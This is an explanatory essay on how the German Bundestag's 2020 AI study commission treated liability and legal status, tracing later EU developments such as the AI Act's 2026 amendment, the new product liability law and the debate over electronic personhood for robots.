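# Liability, legal status and data protection in the German Bundestag's 2020 report on artificial intelligence

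## The study commission and its general approach to AI law

The Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence (*Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*) was a temporary body of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, that examined AI and its social, economic and ecological effects between 2018 and 2020. The Bundestag sets up study commissions to prepare its decisions on large and complicated subjects. They include members of parliament and outside experts, and their recommendations are not binding. Daniela Kolbe of the Social Democrats (SPD) chaired this commission, which was established on 26 June 2018, according to the English summary of its findings (Bundestag, 2020).

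Nineteen members of the Bundestag and nineteen experts sat on the commission. Two of them, Schröder and Röspel (2020), later compiled verbatim extracts from the final report for trade-union readers and count 94 meetings of the full commission and its project groups. The final report (Bundestag paper 19/23700) appeared on 28 October 2020 and runs to about 800 pages. Its core is a general report (*Mantelbericht*) on matters common to all fields, followed by the reports of six project groups on business, government, health, work and education, mobility, and the media. Chapter 5 of the general report, which begins on page 65, covers law.

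Members who rejected a passage could add a dissenting opinion (*Sondervotum*). They added 71, and other members wrote 6 replies. The report therefore includes recommendations that some members opposed. For example, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), the largest group in parliament, dissented from the law chapter's recommendations on data protection.

### The legal terms

If a shop breaks its contract with a customer, the customer can claim compensation. But a pedestrian knocked over by the shop's delivery robot has no contract with anyone involved and needs some other ground for a claim.

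*Fault-based liability* is the ordinary kind. A person who injures somebody intentionally or carelessly must pay for the harm. The pedestrian might sue the operator, the person or organisation that deploys the robot and controls its use, arguing that a careful operator would have replaced a worn sensor. The claim fails if the operator did everything one could reasonably expect.

*Strict liability* (*Gefährdungshaftung*) removes that defence. Anyone who keeps a dangerous thing or carries on a dangerous activity must pay for the harm it causes, even if they were careful. German law imposes this duty on the keepers of cars, for example. It has no general rule of this kind, so parliament has to create each case of strict liability by statute.

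Under *product liability*, the producer must pay for harm caused by a defect in the product. The pedestrian must show that there was a defect, but not that the producer was careless.

The *burden of proof* determines who loses when the facts remain unclear. Suppose nobody can find out why the robot failed to stop. If the burden is on the pedestrian, the pedestrian gets no compensation. If it is on the operator, the operator must pay unless it can show that it was not responsible. When a system's workings are hard to reconstruct, the burden of proof can matter more than which kind of liability applies.

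*Legal personality* is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Humans and companies have it, which is why a company can own property, sue and owe money. A robot does not have it, so it cannot itself owe the pedestrian anything.

*Personal data*, finally, means any information about an identified or identifiable living person. A name qualifies, and so does the robot's video of the pedestrian if someone can work out who is in it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, so it does not cover a data set that no longer counts as personal.

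### Existing law as the starting point

The law chapter begins with the observation that nobody develops or uses AI in a legal vacuum. In the passages that Schröder and Röspel reproduce, the study commission wrote that existing law also governs AI systems, and it listed the statutes it had in mind:

- in many cases, the GDPR and the federal and state data protection acts;
- general civil law in the Civil Code, the Act against Unfair Competition, and copyright law;
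- for public authorities, the Administrative Procedure Act and special administrative rules;
- inside organisations, employment law, employee data protection, the General Equal Treatment Act, workplace safety rules and the works councils' right to a say;
- for products with learning components, safety requirements, with the Product Liability Act and similar rules behind them;
- in particular fields, special rules such as the EU's Medical Devices Regulation or the Road Traffic Act.

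Most of this list would apply when a hospital buys a learning system to read X-rays. The manufacturer must satisfy medical device law before the sale, the hospital owes its patients care under contract, the images are personal data, and the works council may have a say in how staff use the system.

Existing law can also set hard limits on AI without mentioning it. The study commission gave an example from public administration. The German constitution guarantees that a court can review what the state does, and where an official has discretion, the court must know the considerations behind the decision. Since these could not be seen in a neural network, the study commission concluded that an authority could not use such a system for discretionary decisions as long as it remained a black box.

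The weak point of relying on existing law is enforcement. A ban on discrimination covers a hiring program as fully as it covers a personnel manager, but a rejected applicant has to notice the discrimination first. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* describes existing legislation as "insufficient" for the specific challenges of AI, because people often cannot find out why a system reached its decision. This contradicts the study commission less than it seems to, since one can fully accept its claim about which laws apply and still doubt that those laws will work. The study commission's members knew of this difficulty, and although they saw no urgent need for liability rules specific to AI, they asked that standards make the processes in AI systems traceable, so that people could prove what had happened.

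### Sector rules or risk classes

The study commission mostly recommended repairing existing law where it falls short. Its general advice on regulation is in chapter 4 of the general report, on risk, just before the law chapter. It advised legislators to review the rules of each sector and add AI requirements where a particular use creates additional risk. According to the Bundestag summary, supervision should lie mainly with the authorities that already know the sector. Germany should press for a uniform EU strategy that builds on the European Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI, with certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments among the tools. Legislators should confine requirements to high-risk applications rather than treat all AI as suspect, and should justify any demand for transparency by how critical the system is in that use.

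That last point leaves open whether a legislature decides in advance for all sectors which uses are high-risk, or each sector decides for itself.

In 2019 the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the federal government, had proposed a general classification of systems into five levels of "criticality" according to their potential for harm. Systems at the lowest level would be subject to no special duties. At the second level, providers might have to publish a risk assessment, and authorities could carry out checks afterwards. Systems at the third level could need approval before market entry, and those at the fourth could also face continuous oversight through a live data link to the authority. Systems at the fifth level would be completely or partially banned. The members of the study commission disagreed over whether to adopt a general classification of this kind and did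 not resolve the question.

Opponents of assigning AI systems to risk classes in advance can argue that risk depends more on the use than on the software. The same image recognition can sort holiday photographs or look for tumours, and medical device authorities already know how to test the second use. A general scheme would add a second set of paperwork for the same risk. The digital industry association Bitkom (2020) went further in a position paper from the same month as the report. It held that liability law already covers damage from technical devices comprehensively, that liability or market access rules for AI alone make no sense, and that overregulation could badly slow AI development in the EU or even prevent it. Susanne Dehmel, a senior manager at Bitkom, sat on the study commission as an expert.

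However, sector rules protect people only where a sector has rules and an authority to apply them. Medicine and aviation have both. Recruitment has no authority that approves selection software before employers use it, and the same is true of many other areas where people's prospects are decided. Classes fixed in advance close such gaps all at once and let developers know what to expect before they spend money. Trade unions wanted this kind of preventive protection. The service workers' union ver.di, which Lothar Schröder represented, demanded a binding check for dangers before any AI goes into use. In Schröder and Röspel, Schröder judges that the final report agrees with that demand. If he is right, the commission's members were closer to agreement on checks before use than on a general table of classes.

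The objection about context also loses some force if the classes grade how AI is used. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI, proposed considering how badly a system could harm people or other important legal interests and how much room the individual has to act. A bad film recommendation can waste an evening, but the viewer can ignore it. A bad credit score may come from very similar mathematics, but the applicant cannot simply ignore it. Grading uses answers the complaint that classes treat all AI alike, although borderline cases remain and the legislature has to keep the list up to date.

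### The AI Act and its amendment in 2026

The EU settled the dispute in favour of risk classes. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024. It has four risk levels, compared with the Data Ethics Commission's five. The top level now bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers have to manage risks, document the system, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, and the rest carry none.

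An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through a list of uses in areas such as employment, education, credit, policing and the courts. The second applies if the system is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that EU safety legislation already covers and that an outside body must assess. This second way is fairly close to what the study commission had wanted, since it adds AI requirements to existing rules for a sector. The list of uses followed the Data Ethics Commission's approach.

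Most of the high-risk duties have yet to take effect. They were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products, but the EU's legislators postponed them in June 2026. The European Parliament voted for the delay by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards showing companies how to comply. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality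 management, only in October 2026.

The amendment also changed the AI Act's substance, moving it towards the sector model. Where sector law already has AI requirements similar to the Act's, the European Commission may now limit the Act's application. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission can instead add AI requirements to the rules under the Machinery Regulation, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. An AI function that merely assists users or improves performance no longer automatically counts as a safety component if its failure endangers nobody.

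Supervision has partly departed from the study commission's sector-based approach. The European Commission's AI Office oversees systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, a model that can serve many different tasks. National authorities remain responsible for certain fields, including law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions. It is hard to see which sector authority the study commission would have chosen for a chatbot that gives both legal and medical advice.

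Neither camp is satisfied. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to the exemption for machinery. They imagine a forklift whose AI-supported emergency braking fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the brake never engages. Without a record, the driver cannot find out whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

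This is a good test of the sector approach because the protection depends on someone writing the sector rule. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write it. If it meets that date, forklift drivers will wait no longer than patients or lift passengers, for whom the postponed duties begin in the same month. If it is late or writes weaker rules, the change will leave forklift drivers worse off. Standards can help in the meantime, but as Ståhl and Romani argue, a standard cannot create a protection that legislation does not guarantee. The delays support one practical worry about general classes, that duties written for every sector are slow to become instructions an engineer can follow. But so far, the machinery exemption gives little reason to think that sector rules arrive any sooner.

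### The assumption of "weak" AI

The study commission limited this advice to "weak" AI, meaning systems already in use or realistically usable within a few years, and mainly to learning systems, which adjust how they work by training on data. In the extracts that Schröder and Röspel compiled, the members stated that no AI system came anywhere near human abilities. Researchers disagreed about how near such systems could ever come, and the study commission thought they were very unlikely to come near in the short or medium term. This premise was convenient for a law chapter because a tool with a narrow task has an identifiable user and usually an identifiable sector.

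Six years later the premise holds only in part. METR, an independent organisation, tests AI models on tasks that people have also completed, and measures each task's difficulty by how long people needed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are quickly improving at the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. In METR's original results the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update adds far longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Training has brought the largest gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Models are weaker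 at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America also reports that models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, and that models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Today's agents therefore still lack the full range of human ability, but the statement that nothing comes near it is out of date for work with checkable answers. For the law, the length of the tasks probably matters more than the comparison with humans, because an agent that works through a long task on its own gives its operator far fewer chances to notice a mistake than the tools the study commission had in view.

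## Civil liability: why the report saw no urgent need for new rules

Chapter 5.5 of the general report deals with liability. According to the Bundestag summary, the study commission considered the existing liability system "fundamentally suited" to compensating people for damage from AI systems. It saw no urgent need for special rules at the time, but asked for the traceability standards mentioned earlier.

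This conclusion assumes that some person or company is always liable when an AI system does harm, that the injured person can prove the case, and that the law is technology-neutral, so that rules written with lifts and X-ray machines in mind also work for a program that learns. The request for traceable systems suggests that the members were least sure about proof.

The health project group treated "liability and approval" as a single field of action, with its own recommendations. The pairing makes sense in medicine because the approval file a manufacturer compiles for a device is often the best evidence of what the device should have been able to do.

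### A missed tumour under the 1989 rules

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a learning system to look for tumours in lung scans. A software company sold the system in 2021. It runs on the company's servers, receives updates and keeps learning from new images. In 2025 the system marks nothing on a patient's scan, and the radiologist who checks the result sees nothing either. A year later the patient has advanced cancer, and an expert can point to a faint shadow on the old scan.

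The patient's treatment contract entitles her to care at the accepted professional standard. If a careful radiologist would have seen the shadow, she has an ordinary claim against the hospital. The hospital is liable for its staff's mistakes, and it cannot excuse them on the grounds that the software missed the shadow too.

Suppose, however, that a careful radiologist could have missed the shadow, while the software had reliably found such shadows in tests. If the hospital chose an approved system, trained its staff and followed the instructions, nobody there was careless. The patient's best argument is then a rule in the Civil Code that presumes a treatment error when a risk the hospital can fully control injures a patient. German courts have applied this principle to faulty equipment. The hospital will reply that it can inspect a ventilator's hoses but not what a neural network has learned.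 It is hard to predict which side would win.

Even if the patient proves an error, she normally has to show that earlier treatment would have spared her some of the harm. The burden of proof shifts to the hospital if the error was gross, but relying on an approved system will rarely look like a gross error.

The patient can also sue the software company on two grounds. The first is section 823 of the Civil Code, the general rule on fault-based liability outside contracts. She has to prove that the product was defective when it left the company, and the company must then show that it was not careless. The Federal Court of Justice introduced this reversal of the burden of proof in 1968, in a case about a poultry vaccine. Producers must also monitor how their products perform after sale. The second ground is the Product Liability Act of 1989, under which the patient has to prove the defect,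 her injury and the connection between them.

Both claims can fail for reasons that have little to do with whether she deserves compensation:

- The 1989 Act covers movable things and electricity. A scanner with built-in software clearly counts, but lawyers have long disagreed about software that a customer downloads or uses on a remote server.
- No system finds every tumour, so one miss does not prove a defect. The patient would need error rates on comparable scans, which the company has and she does not. The network's internal calculations will not tell her why it ignored this shadow.
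- Under the Act, the company escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the sale. A system that got worse while learning from the hospital's own images gives it this argument.
- If the scanner and the software come from different firms, each can blame the other.
- The company is also not liable under the Act if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science and technology at the time of sale. It could try this defence for a blind spot in recognising a rare kind of tumour.

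The premise of technological neutrality is therefore weaker than it first seems. The 1989 Act never mentions AI and so does not discriminate against it, but its rules were designed for products that are finished when they leave the factory. Two of these five obstacles exist because learning software is not such a product.

### Employees, machines and strict liability

The patient can always sue somebody, but may not be entitled to compensation. Whether this is a gap in the law depends on the comparison. A patient whose tumour is missed by a careful doctor also gets no compensation, and few people consider that a flaw in the law.

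Under section 278 of the Civil Code, a party that uses other people to perform a contract is liable for their mistakes as for its own. In its 2019 opinion, the Data Ethics Commission proposed applying the same idea to autonomous systems that take over such people's work. For example, the commission said that a bank that lets a system check customers' creditworthiness should be liable at least to the same extent as if an employee had done the checking.

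This would help the patient if the software had replaced a second radiologist. The hospital would have had to pay for that colleague's carelessness, and without the proposed rule it can reduce its liability by buying a machine. But it is hard to decide what carelessness means for a machine. An expert group that advised the European Commission suggested in 2019 that courts start from the standard for humans, and move to the standard of comparable technology once machines do better than people. That is workable for reading scans, where one can measure how well both perform. The hospital's duties would then grow stricter as the technology improved. Because the proposed rule concerns the performance of contracts, it would not help a pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot.

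Strict liability would cover the pedestrian too. Herbert Zech, who wrote the expert opinion on autonomous systems for the German lawyers' congress (*Deutscher Juristentag*), based his argument on the incentives that liability creates. Fault-based liability encourages people to take the precautions a court would require. Strict liability makes them pay for all the harm, so they also have a reason to look for precautions that nobody yet requires and to consider whether to use the system at all. This matters most with a new technology, because courts do not yet know what counts as adequate care. Zech added that liability can only influence people who have some control over the risk. He considered social insurance a possible answer where several networked systems interact and nobody can tell who controlled what.

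Gerhard Wagner, a professor of civil law in Berlin, argued that control over an autonomous system lies mainly with its producer. A driver decides how an ordinary car behaves, but the user of an autonomous system can do little beyond switching it on and maintaining it. The producer's design determines how every copy behaves. Wagner also warned against judging such a system by a single accident that a human would have avoided. It makes different mistakes from people and can still be safer overall, so a court should look at its whole record. His point about control is a good argument for holding producers liable, but judging a system by its whole record makes a defect harder to prove, which strengthens the case for liability that does not require a defect.

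Industry associations rejected a special regime. Bitkom considered liability law, product safety rules and bans on discrimination adequate protection. ZVEI (2021), the association of the electrical industry, called an additional regime for AI hasty and unnecessary, and denied that AI is inherently more dangerous. ZVEI has a point about scope, since parliament creates strict liability for one kind of danger at a time and AI can involve many different kinds.

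Strict liability also seems less suited to machines that give advice, such as diagnostic software, than to machines that move among people. A car injures someone who was healthy, whereas the software fails to stop a disease the patient already had. If a hospital had to pay for every tumour its software missed, but only for careless misses by its radiologists, it would have a reason not to use the software even if the software saved lives. A rule for such systems would therefore need a standard of adequate performance, which would reopen most of the dispute about defects.

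Bitkom worried that liability rules could slow AI down, but companies can evidently fear unclear rules as well as strict ones. The European Commission later cited a 2020 survey of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet started. Liability was the external obstacle they named most often, at 43 percent.

The political aims stated in 2020 did not settle whether AI needed new liability rules. The European Commission had published a report on safety and liability with its white paper, and asked whether AI called for strict liability or an easier burden of proof. In its response, the German federal government said it aimed to make Germany and Europe a leading location for AI. The governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, proposed a Bundestag statement on the white paper. Their motion, *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020),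 called for AI that improves people's lives and follows European values. Someone with these aims could want light liability to attract developers, or heavier liability to win patients' trust.

The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, a working group of the German states' justice ministries, treated strict liability and product liability separately in an April 2019 report on "robotic law". The distinction is useful because a legislature can fix the rules for producers without making every operator strictly liable.

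### The European Parliament's scheme for operators

On 20 October 2020, eight days before the study commission's report appeared, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a regulation on operators' liability. It voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, and attached a draft. Like the study commission, Parliament thought the existing regimes worked well and needed no complete revision. But it considered specific adjustments necessary because AI systems are opaque and connected and can change through updates and learning.

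The draft made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable. They could not escape liability by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously, but only by showing force majeure, an outside event beyond their control. They would owe up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for damage to property or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. They would also have to carry insurance. For all other AI systems, liability would still depend on fault, but the operator would have to prove that it had taken care, for example in selecting, monitoring and updating the system.

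"Operator" covered two kinds of party. The frontend operator has some control over the risk and benefits from the system's use, as the hospital does. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and support, which fits the software company fairly well. If the legislature had listed tumour detection as high-risk, the patient could have claimed up to €2 million without proving carelessness or a defect. Otherwise, the hospital would have had to prove that it took due care to avoid liability. The patient would still have had to show that the missed finding made her condition worse.

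The caps made the risk easier to insure, but they would have left a badly injured young person without enough money for lifelong care. On Wagner's reasoning, the scheme also held the wrong party liable first, since a hospital cannot redesign the software. It was simpler for victims, though, because they usually know which hospital treated them but often not who trained the network.

### From two proposed directives to one

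The European Commission did not adopt this scheme. In September 2022 it proposed two directives, laws that member states must turn into national law. The AI Liability Directive would have kept fault-based liability but made claims easier to prove. A court could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. For instance, if the patient proved that the hospital had ignored the instructions for use, the court could have presumed that this caused the system's failure to mark the tumour. The proposal did not include strict liability but provided for a later review of whether it was needed.

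The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect the member states and the Parliament to agree, and it did so later that year. National law therefore still governs claims against operators, and the patient's position against the hospital is much the same as in 2020.

The second proposal became the Product Liability Directive 2024/2853. The German bill to implement it is the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), number 21/4297. It had its first reading on 4 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). The legal affairs committee held a hearing on 13 April. The Bundestag's *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (2026) collects the experts' written statements, including one by Christiane Wendehorst, who had co-chaired the Data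 Ethics Commission.

*Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced the final vote on the new product liability law for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that week that the Bundestag had passed it. The law applies from 9 December 2026 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

### The missed tumour under the new rules

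Suppose now that the company first sells its system in January 2027 and the same thing happens. The details below follow the government's bill.

Software now counts as a product however the company supplies it, even if the system runs on a remote server. The exception for open-source software developed or supplied outside a business does not help a commercial producer.

The producer can mostly no longer argue that the defect arose after the sale. It keeps control of its product as long as it can supply updates, and it can be liable for a bad update or for failing to provide one that safety requires. When a court decides whether the product was defective, it must also consider the effects of the product's ability to keep learning. The producer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the court now considers what could be discovered when the product left the producer's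 control. If researchers publish evidence of the blind spot in 2028 and the company is still updating the system, it cannot rely on what anyone knew in January 2027.

If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the makers of both are liable, and the patient can claim the full sum from either. The bill's explanatory notes give the example of a self-driving car that crashes because its navigation service fails. The carmaker and the service provider are both liable, alongside the car's keeper. The victim can claim from the keeper's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the two companies. Hospital patients have no strictly liable party equivalent to the keeper, so the claim against the producer matters more for them. If the producer is outside the EU, the patient can turn to the importer or the producer's representative, and failing that to others in the supply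 chain.

The rules on proof change most. The patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The old scan and an expert's opinion might be enough. The court then orders the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as test results and error rates, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. If the company refuses to comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

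The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. Returning the same result for every scan would be an obvious malfunction, but missing a faint shadow probably would not. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure because of technical or scientific complexity, the patient only has to show that a defect is likely. The same applies to the link between the defect and her injury, which may make it easier to show what earlier treatment would have achieved.

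Courts still have to decide what degree of likelihood is enough. The government does not seem to expect many disputes about disclosure. It estimates that these rules will cost the state courts around €35,000 a year and companies around €26,000, which is very little for a country of Germany's size. If that estimate is right, Bitkom's fear of a heavy burden looks exaggerated, but patients may also be hoping for too much from the rules.

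The study commission's request for traceability matters here because a court can only order a company to hand over evidence that exists, and the system may not have recorded which version analysed the scan. The AI Act's duty to keep logs would help, but it applies to medical devices only from August 2028. Until then, the patient depends on medical device law and on what the company chose to record.

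The new law also does not cover all harm from AI. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Someone wrongly refused a loan because of a faulty program has suffered none of these and must rely on other law, such as the rules on discrimination or data protection.

The bill also covers only newer products, so the 1989 Act continues to govern everything that companies put on the market or into service up to and including 8 December 2026. The Directive originally covered products marketed after 9 December, which left out those marketed on that day. Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date to 8 December. The patient whose scan the 2021 system misread in 2025 therefore has to sue under the old Act. If the same system misreads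 another patient's scan in 2027, she could argue that retraining had modified it so substantially that it had become a new product, and the Directive's recitals support treating substantial modifications this way. Without such a change, the old Act will apply to her as well.

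## The electronic person: should an AI system be liable itself?

In every claim discussed so far, the injured person sues a human or a company. An *electronic person* would be a new kind of defendant, an autonomous machine whose legal status requires it to pay compensation for the damage it causes.

The idea became widely known through the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution of 16 February 2017. Paragraph 59 asked the European Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the implications of all possible legal solutions when it assessed a future law. It listed six, under the letters (a) to (f):

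- compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, as with cars;
- a compensation fund, which would not only pay for damage that insurance does not cover;
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into the fund or jointly insure the robot;
- a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, and between a one-off fee and regular contributions;
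- an EU register, in which anyone could look up a robot's number and find the fund behind it, its contributors and any limit on liability for property damage;
- "in the long run", the status of electronic person for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to make good any damage they cause.

This was much weaker than a demand for robot personhood. In paragraph 56, Parliament said that responsibility must, for the time being, lie with a human and not a robot. In the annex, which sets out what it wanted in the law, Parliament asked for insurance, a fund and a register but did not mention the new status.

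The proposal was also about physical robots. Parliament's criteria for a "smart robot" include at least a minor physical support, so a delivery robot would qualify, but tumour-detection software on a company's server probably would not.

Parliament's reason was a supposed gap in liability. The resolution argues that the traditional rules cannot identify who must pay if a robot takes its own decisions. Yet it also acknowledges that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. The gap is therefore limited to cases in which nobody was careless, nobody can prove a defect and no statute imposes strict liability.

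### Debts, blame and rights

Arguments about electronic persons often run together owing money, deserving blame and having rights.

German law gives a GmbH, the German private limited company, legal personality because a debtor separate from its owners is useful, not because anyone thinks the company has a conscience. Hawighorst (2026), in *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*, argues that the legislature confers this status, within constitutional limits, and so could extend it to AI systems.

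Blame, unlike payment, presupposes someone who can understand reasons and act on them. German law sometimes separates the two even among humans. A child under seven is not responsible for damage it causes, but under section 829 of the Civil Code a court can still order a wealthy child to pay if the victim cannot get compensation from a supervisor and fairness requires it.

Finally, a being might have rights for its own sake, for example because it can suffer. The law can protect such a being without making it a person, as it does with animals. The electronic person proposal had little to do with this question. A May 2016 draft by Parliament's legal affairs committee included "specific rights and obligations" for robots, but the final text omitted the rights and kept the duty to compensate for damage. Proof that a robot can suffer would not settle who should pay when it injures a pedestrian.

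### Responsibility in the study commission's report

The Bundestag's summary of the study commission's findings does not mention the electronic person. Two statements in the general report are relevant to the proposal, but neither endorses nor rejects it.

The study commission wrote in its ethics chapter (chapter 6.1, page 79, in the extracts by Schröder and Röspel) that machines can do more and more but do not become more responsible, because "only a human can bear responsibility". It also warned against reading too much into words such as "learning", "judging" and "acting" when they describe weak AI. Schröder judges that the report is in line with a demand by the union ver.di that nobody should misuse AI to disguise human responsibility.

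The sentence on page 79 is plausible as a moral claim, but it would be wrong as a statement about compensation, since companies are liable for damage every day. The moral claim rules out blaming the robot instead of its makers. It is still compatible with a fund in the robot's name that pays victims, as long as the humans involved remain answerable for what they did.

The other statement is the finding in chapter 5.5 that existing liability law is fundamentally suited to damage from AI. If so, there was no urgent need in 2020 to make AI systems themselves liable. But one could accept the finding and still want electronic personhood for another purpose, such as contracts that software negotiates. The study commission was also assessing weak AI, whereas the European Parliament had treated the electronic person as a long-term option.

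### The case for the status

If a delivery robot were an electronic person, the robot itself would owe compensation to a pedestrian it injured, even where existing law holds nobody liable.

The status would also make it simpler for the pedestrian to claim, because she would not have to find out whether the sensor, the software or the operator's settings caused the accident. She could look up the robot's number and claim from its fund, and the companies could settle their contributions among themselves.

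Some legal scholars had made such proposals long before Parliament did. Hawighorst cites, among others, Gunther Teubner in 2006 and Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2010 for treating automata as bearers of rights. In *Die elektronische Person* (2021), Kleiner drafted a status that covers both liability and the attribution of a system's acts in legal dealings.

Attribution is difficult in contract law. A printing firm might tell a program to keep paper in stock, and the program might find a supplier, negotiate with the supplier's software and order forty tonnes, far more than the firm can store. Is the firm bound? The 2017 resolution went too far in claiming that machines which choose their contract partners and negotiate terms make the traditional rules inapplicable. In a 2012 case about an automated flight booking, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the declaration comes from the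 company that uses the computer system, not from the system. This reasoning works well for a program with fixed rules, but it is less convincing when the firm could not have predicted what the program would agree to.

A human buyer who ordered the paper would be the firm's agent, and the law has detailed rules on when an agent's promises bind the firm. A program cannot be an agent in this sense because it has no legal capacity. Teubner and Anna Beckers therefore favour *partial legal capacity*, under which the software could act as a representative and its user would be liable for its wrong decisions much as for an employee's. In *Rechtsfähigkeit von KI*, Hanzl and Reinisch discuss partial capacity as a possible compromise between full legal personality and none.

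This is probably the best argument for giving software some legal status, but it does not support an electronic person that pays its own debts. Teubner and Beckers reject that version and propose that the human or company behind the software pays. Where the software performs an existing contract, the Data Ethics Commission's proposal to treat machines like employees would lead to a similar result without any new legal status.

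### The case against it

In March 2018 the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans wrote an open letter asking the European Commission not to create electronic persons (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). By mid-April more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed it (Euronews, 2018), and UP' Magazine later counted 220 signatories. They called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and thought science fiction had distorted Parliament's picture of robots. According to the Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, they also complained that the resolution rested on a superficial understanding of how unpredictable robots are and how they learn.

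The signatories argued that neither existing model of a legal person, the human being or the company, fits a robot. If the law modelled a robot on a human being, it would have to grant the robot human rights, which could breach human rights law. The company model fails because a company needs humans to represent and direct it.

The point about human rights is weaker than it sounds, because a legislature can create a legal person that can owe debts without giving it dignity or a right to wages, as it does with companies. But the German constitution extends fundamental rights to domestic legal persons, including companies, as far as the nature of each right allows. If a robot became a legal person, its operator might later invoke the robot's property rights against a regulator.

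The argument about representation is stronger, because somebody has to receive the pedestrian's claim, instruct a lawyer and manage the fund. A statute could require the robot to have a human representative, but the result would be much like a company that owns one robot.

In *Philosophical Reflections on AI Responsibility*, Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin object on more general grounds. In their view, nobody can be responsible without enough reason, freedom and autonomy, and they do not expect even complex AI systems to reach that level any time soon. They would object even if insurance compensated every victim adequately.

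A defender of electronic personhood can answer that a company has no reason or freedom either. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin could reply that a company decides through humans who have both, whereas the electronic person is meant for decisions that nobody can trace to a human. The dispute then depends on whether anyone who owes compensation must also be responsible in their sense. Section 829 suggests not, since it can require a wealthy child to pay compensation without being responsible. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin's argument is a good reason to avoid the language of guilt, but it does not by itself show that a fund with a legal name would be a mistake.

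The practical objection is that a robot can pay only with money humans have given it, since it has no savings and earns nothing unless its owner lets it keep the income. A judgment would not deter the robot either, and the people who could install a better sensor have less financial reason to do so if the robot's fund absorbs the loss.

### A robot with €50,000

Suppose the operator registers the delivery robot as an electronic person and gives it a €50,000 fund. The robot injures a 25-year-old pedestrian so badly that her care will cost €2 million.

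If the robot is liable instead of the operator and the producer, she receives 2.5 percent of what she needs. She, her family and the social insurance system have to cover the remaining €1.95 million. Companies would have an incentive to register every robot separately with the smallest fund the law allowed.

Businesses have already done this with companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, the owner of a taxi business was alleged to have divided his cabs among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. A pedestrian who was severely injured by one of the cabs tried to recover damages from the owner's personal assets. The state's highest court held that inadequate assets and insurance were not enough to disregard the corporation.

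Paragraph 52 of the 2017 resolution guards against this result. It says that a future law should not restrict the extent of compensation merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. A €50,000 limit on the pedestrian's claim would be hard to reconcile with that. The paragraph excludes property damage, however, so it would not apply if the robot had set fire to a warehouse.

The result is better if the electronic person is liable in addition to everyone else. The pedestrian keeps her claims against the operator and the producer, and if those claims fail, she still gets €50,000. This version helps her very little, but it largely answers the fear that producers will use their machines to avoid liability.

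Compulsory insurance for €2 million would help her, but the policy can just as easily cover the operator as the robot. Combined with strict liability for the operator, it would pay her the same amount and give her one defendant, and no one would have to decide whether a robot is a legal person. German law already handles car accidents this way.

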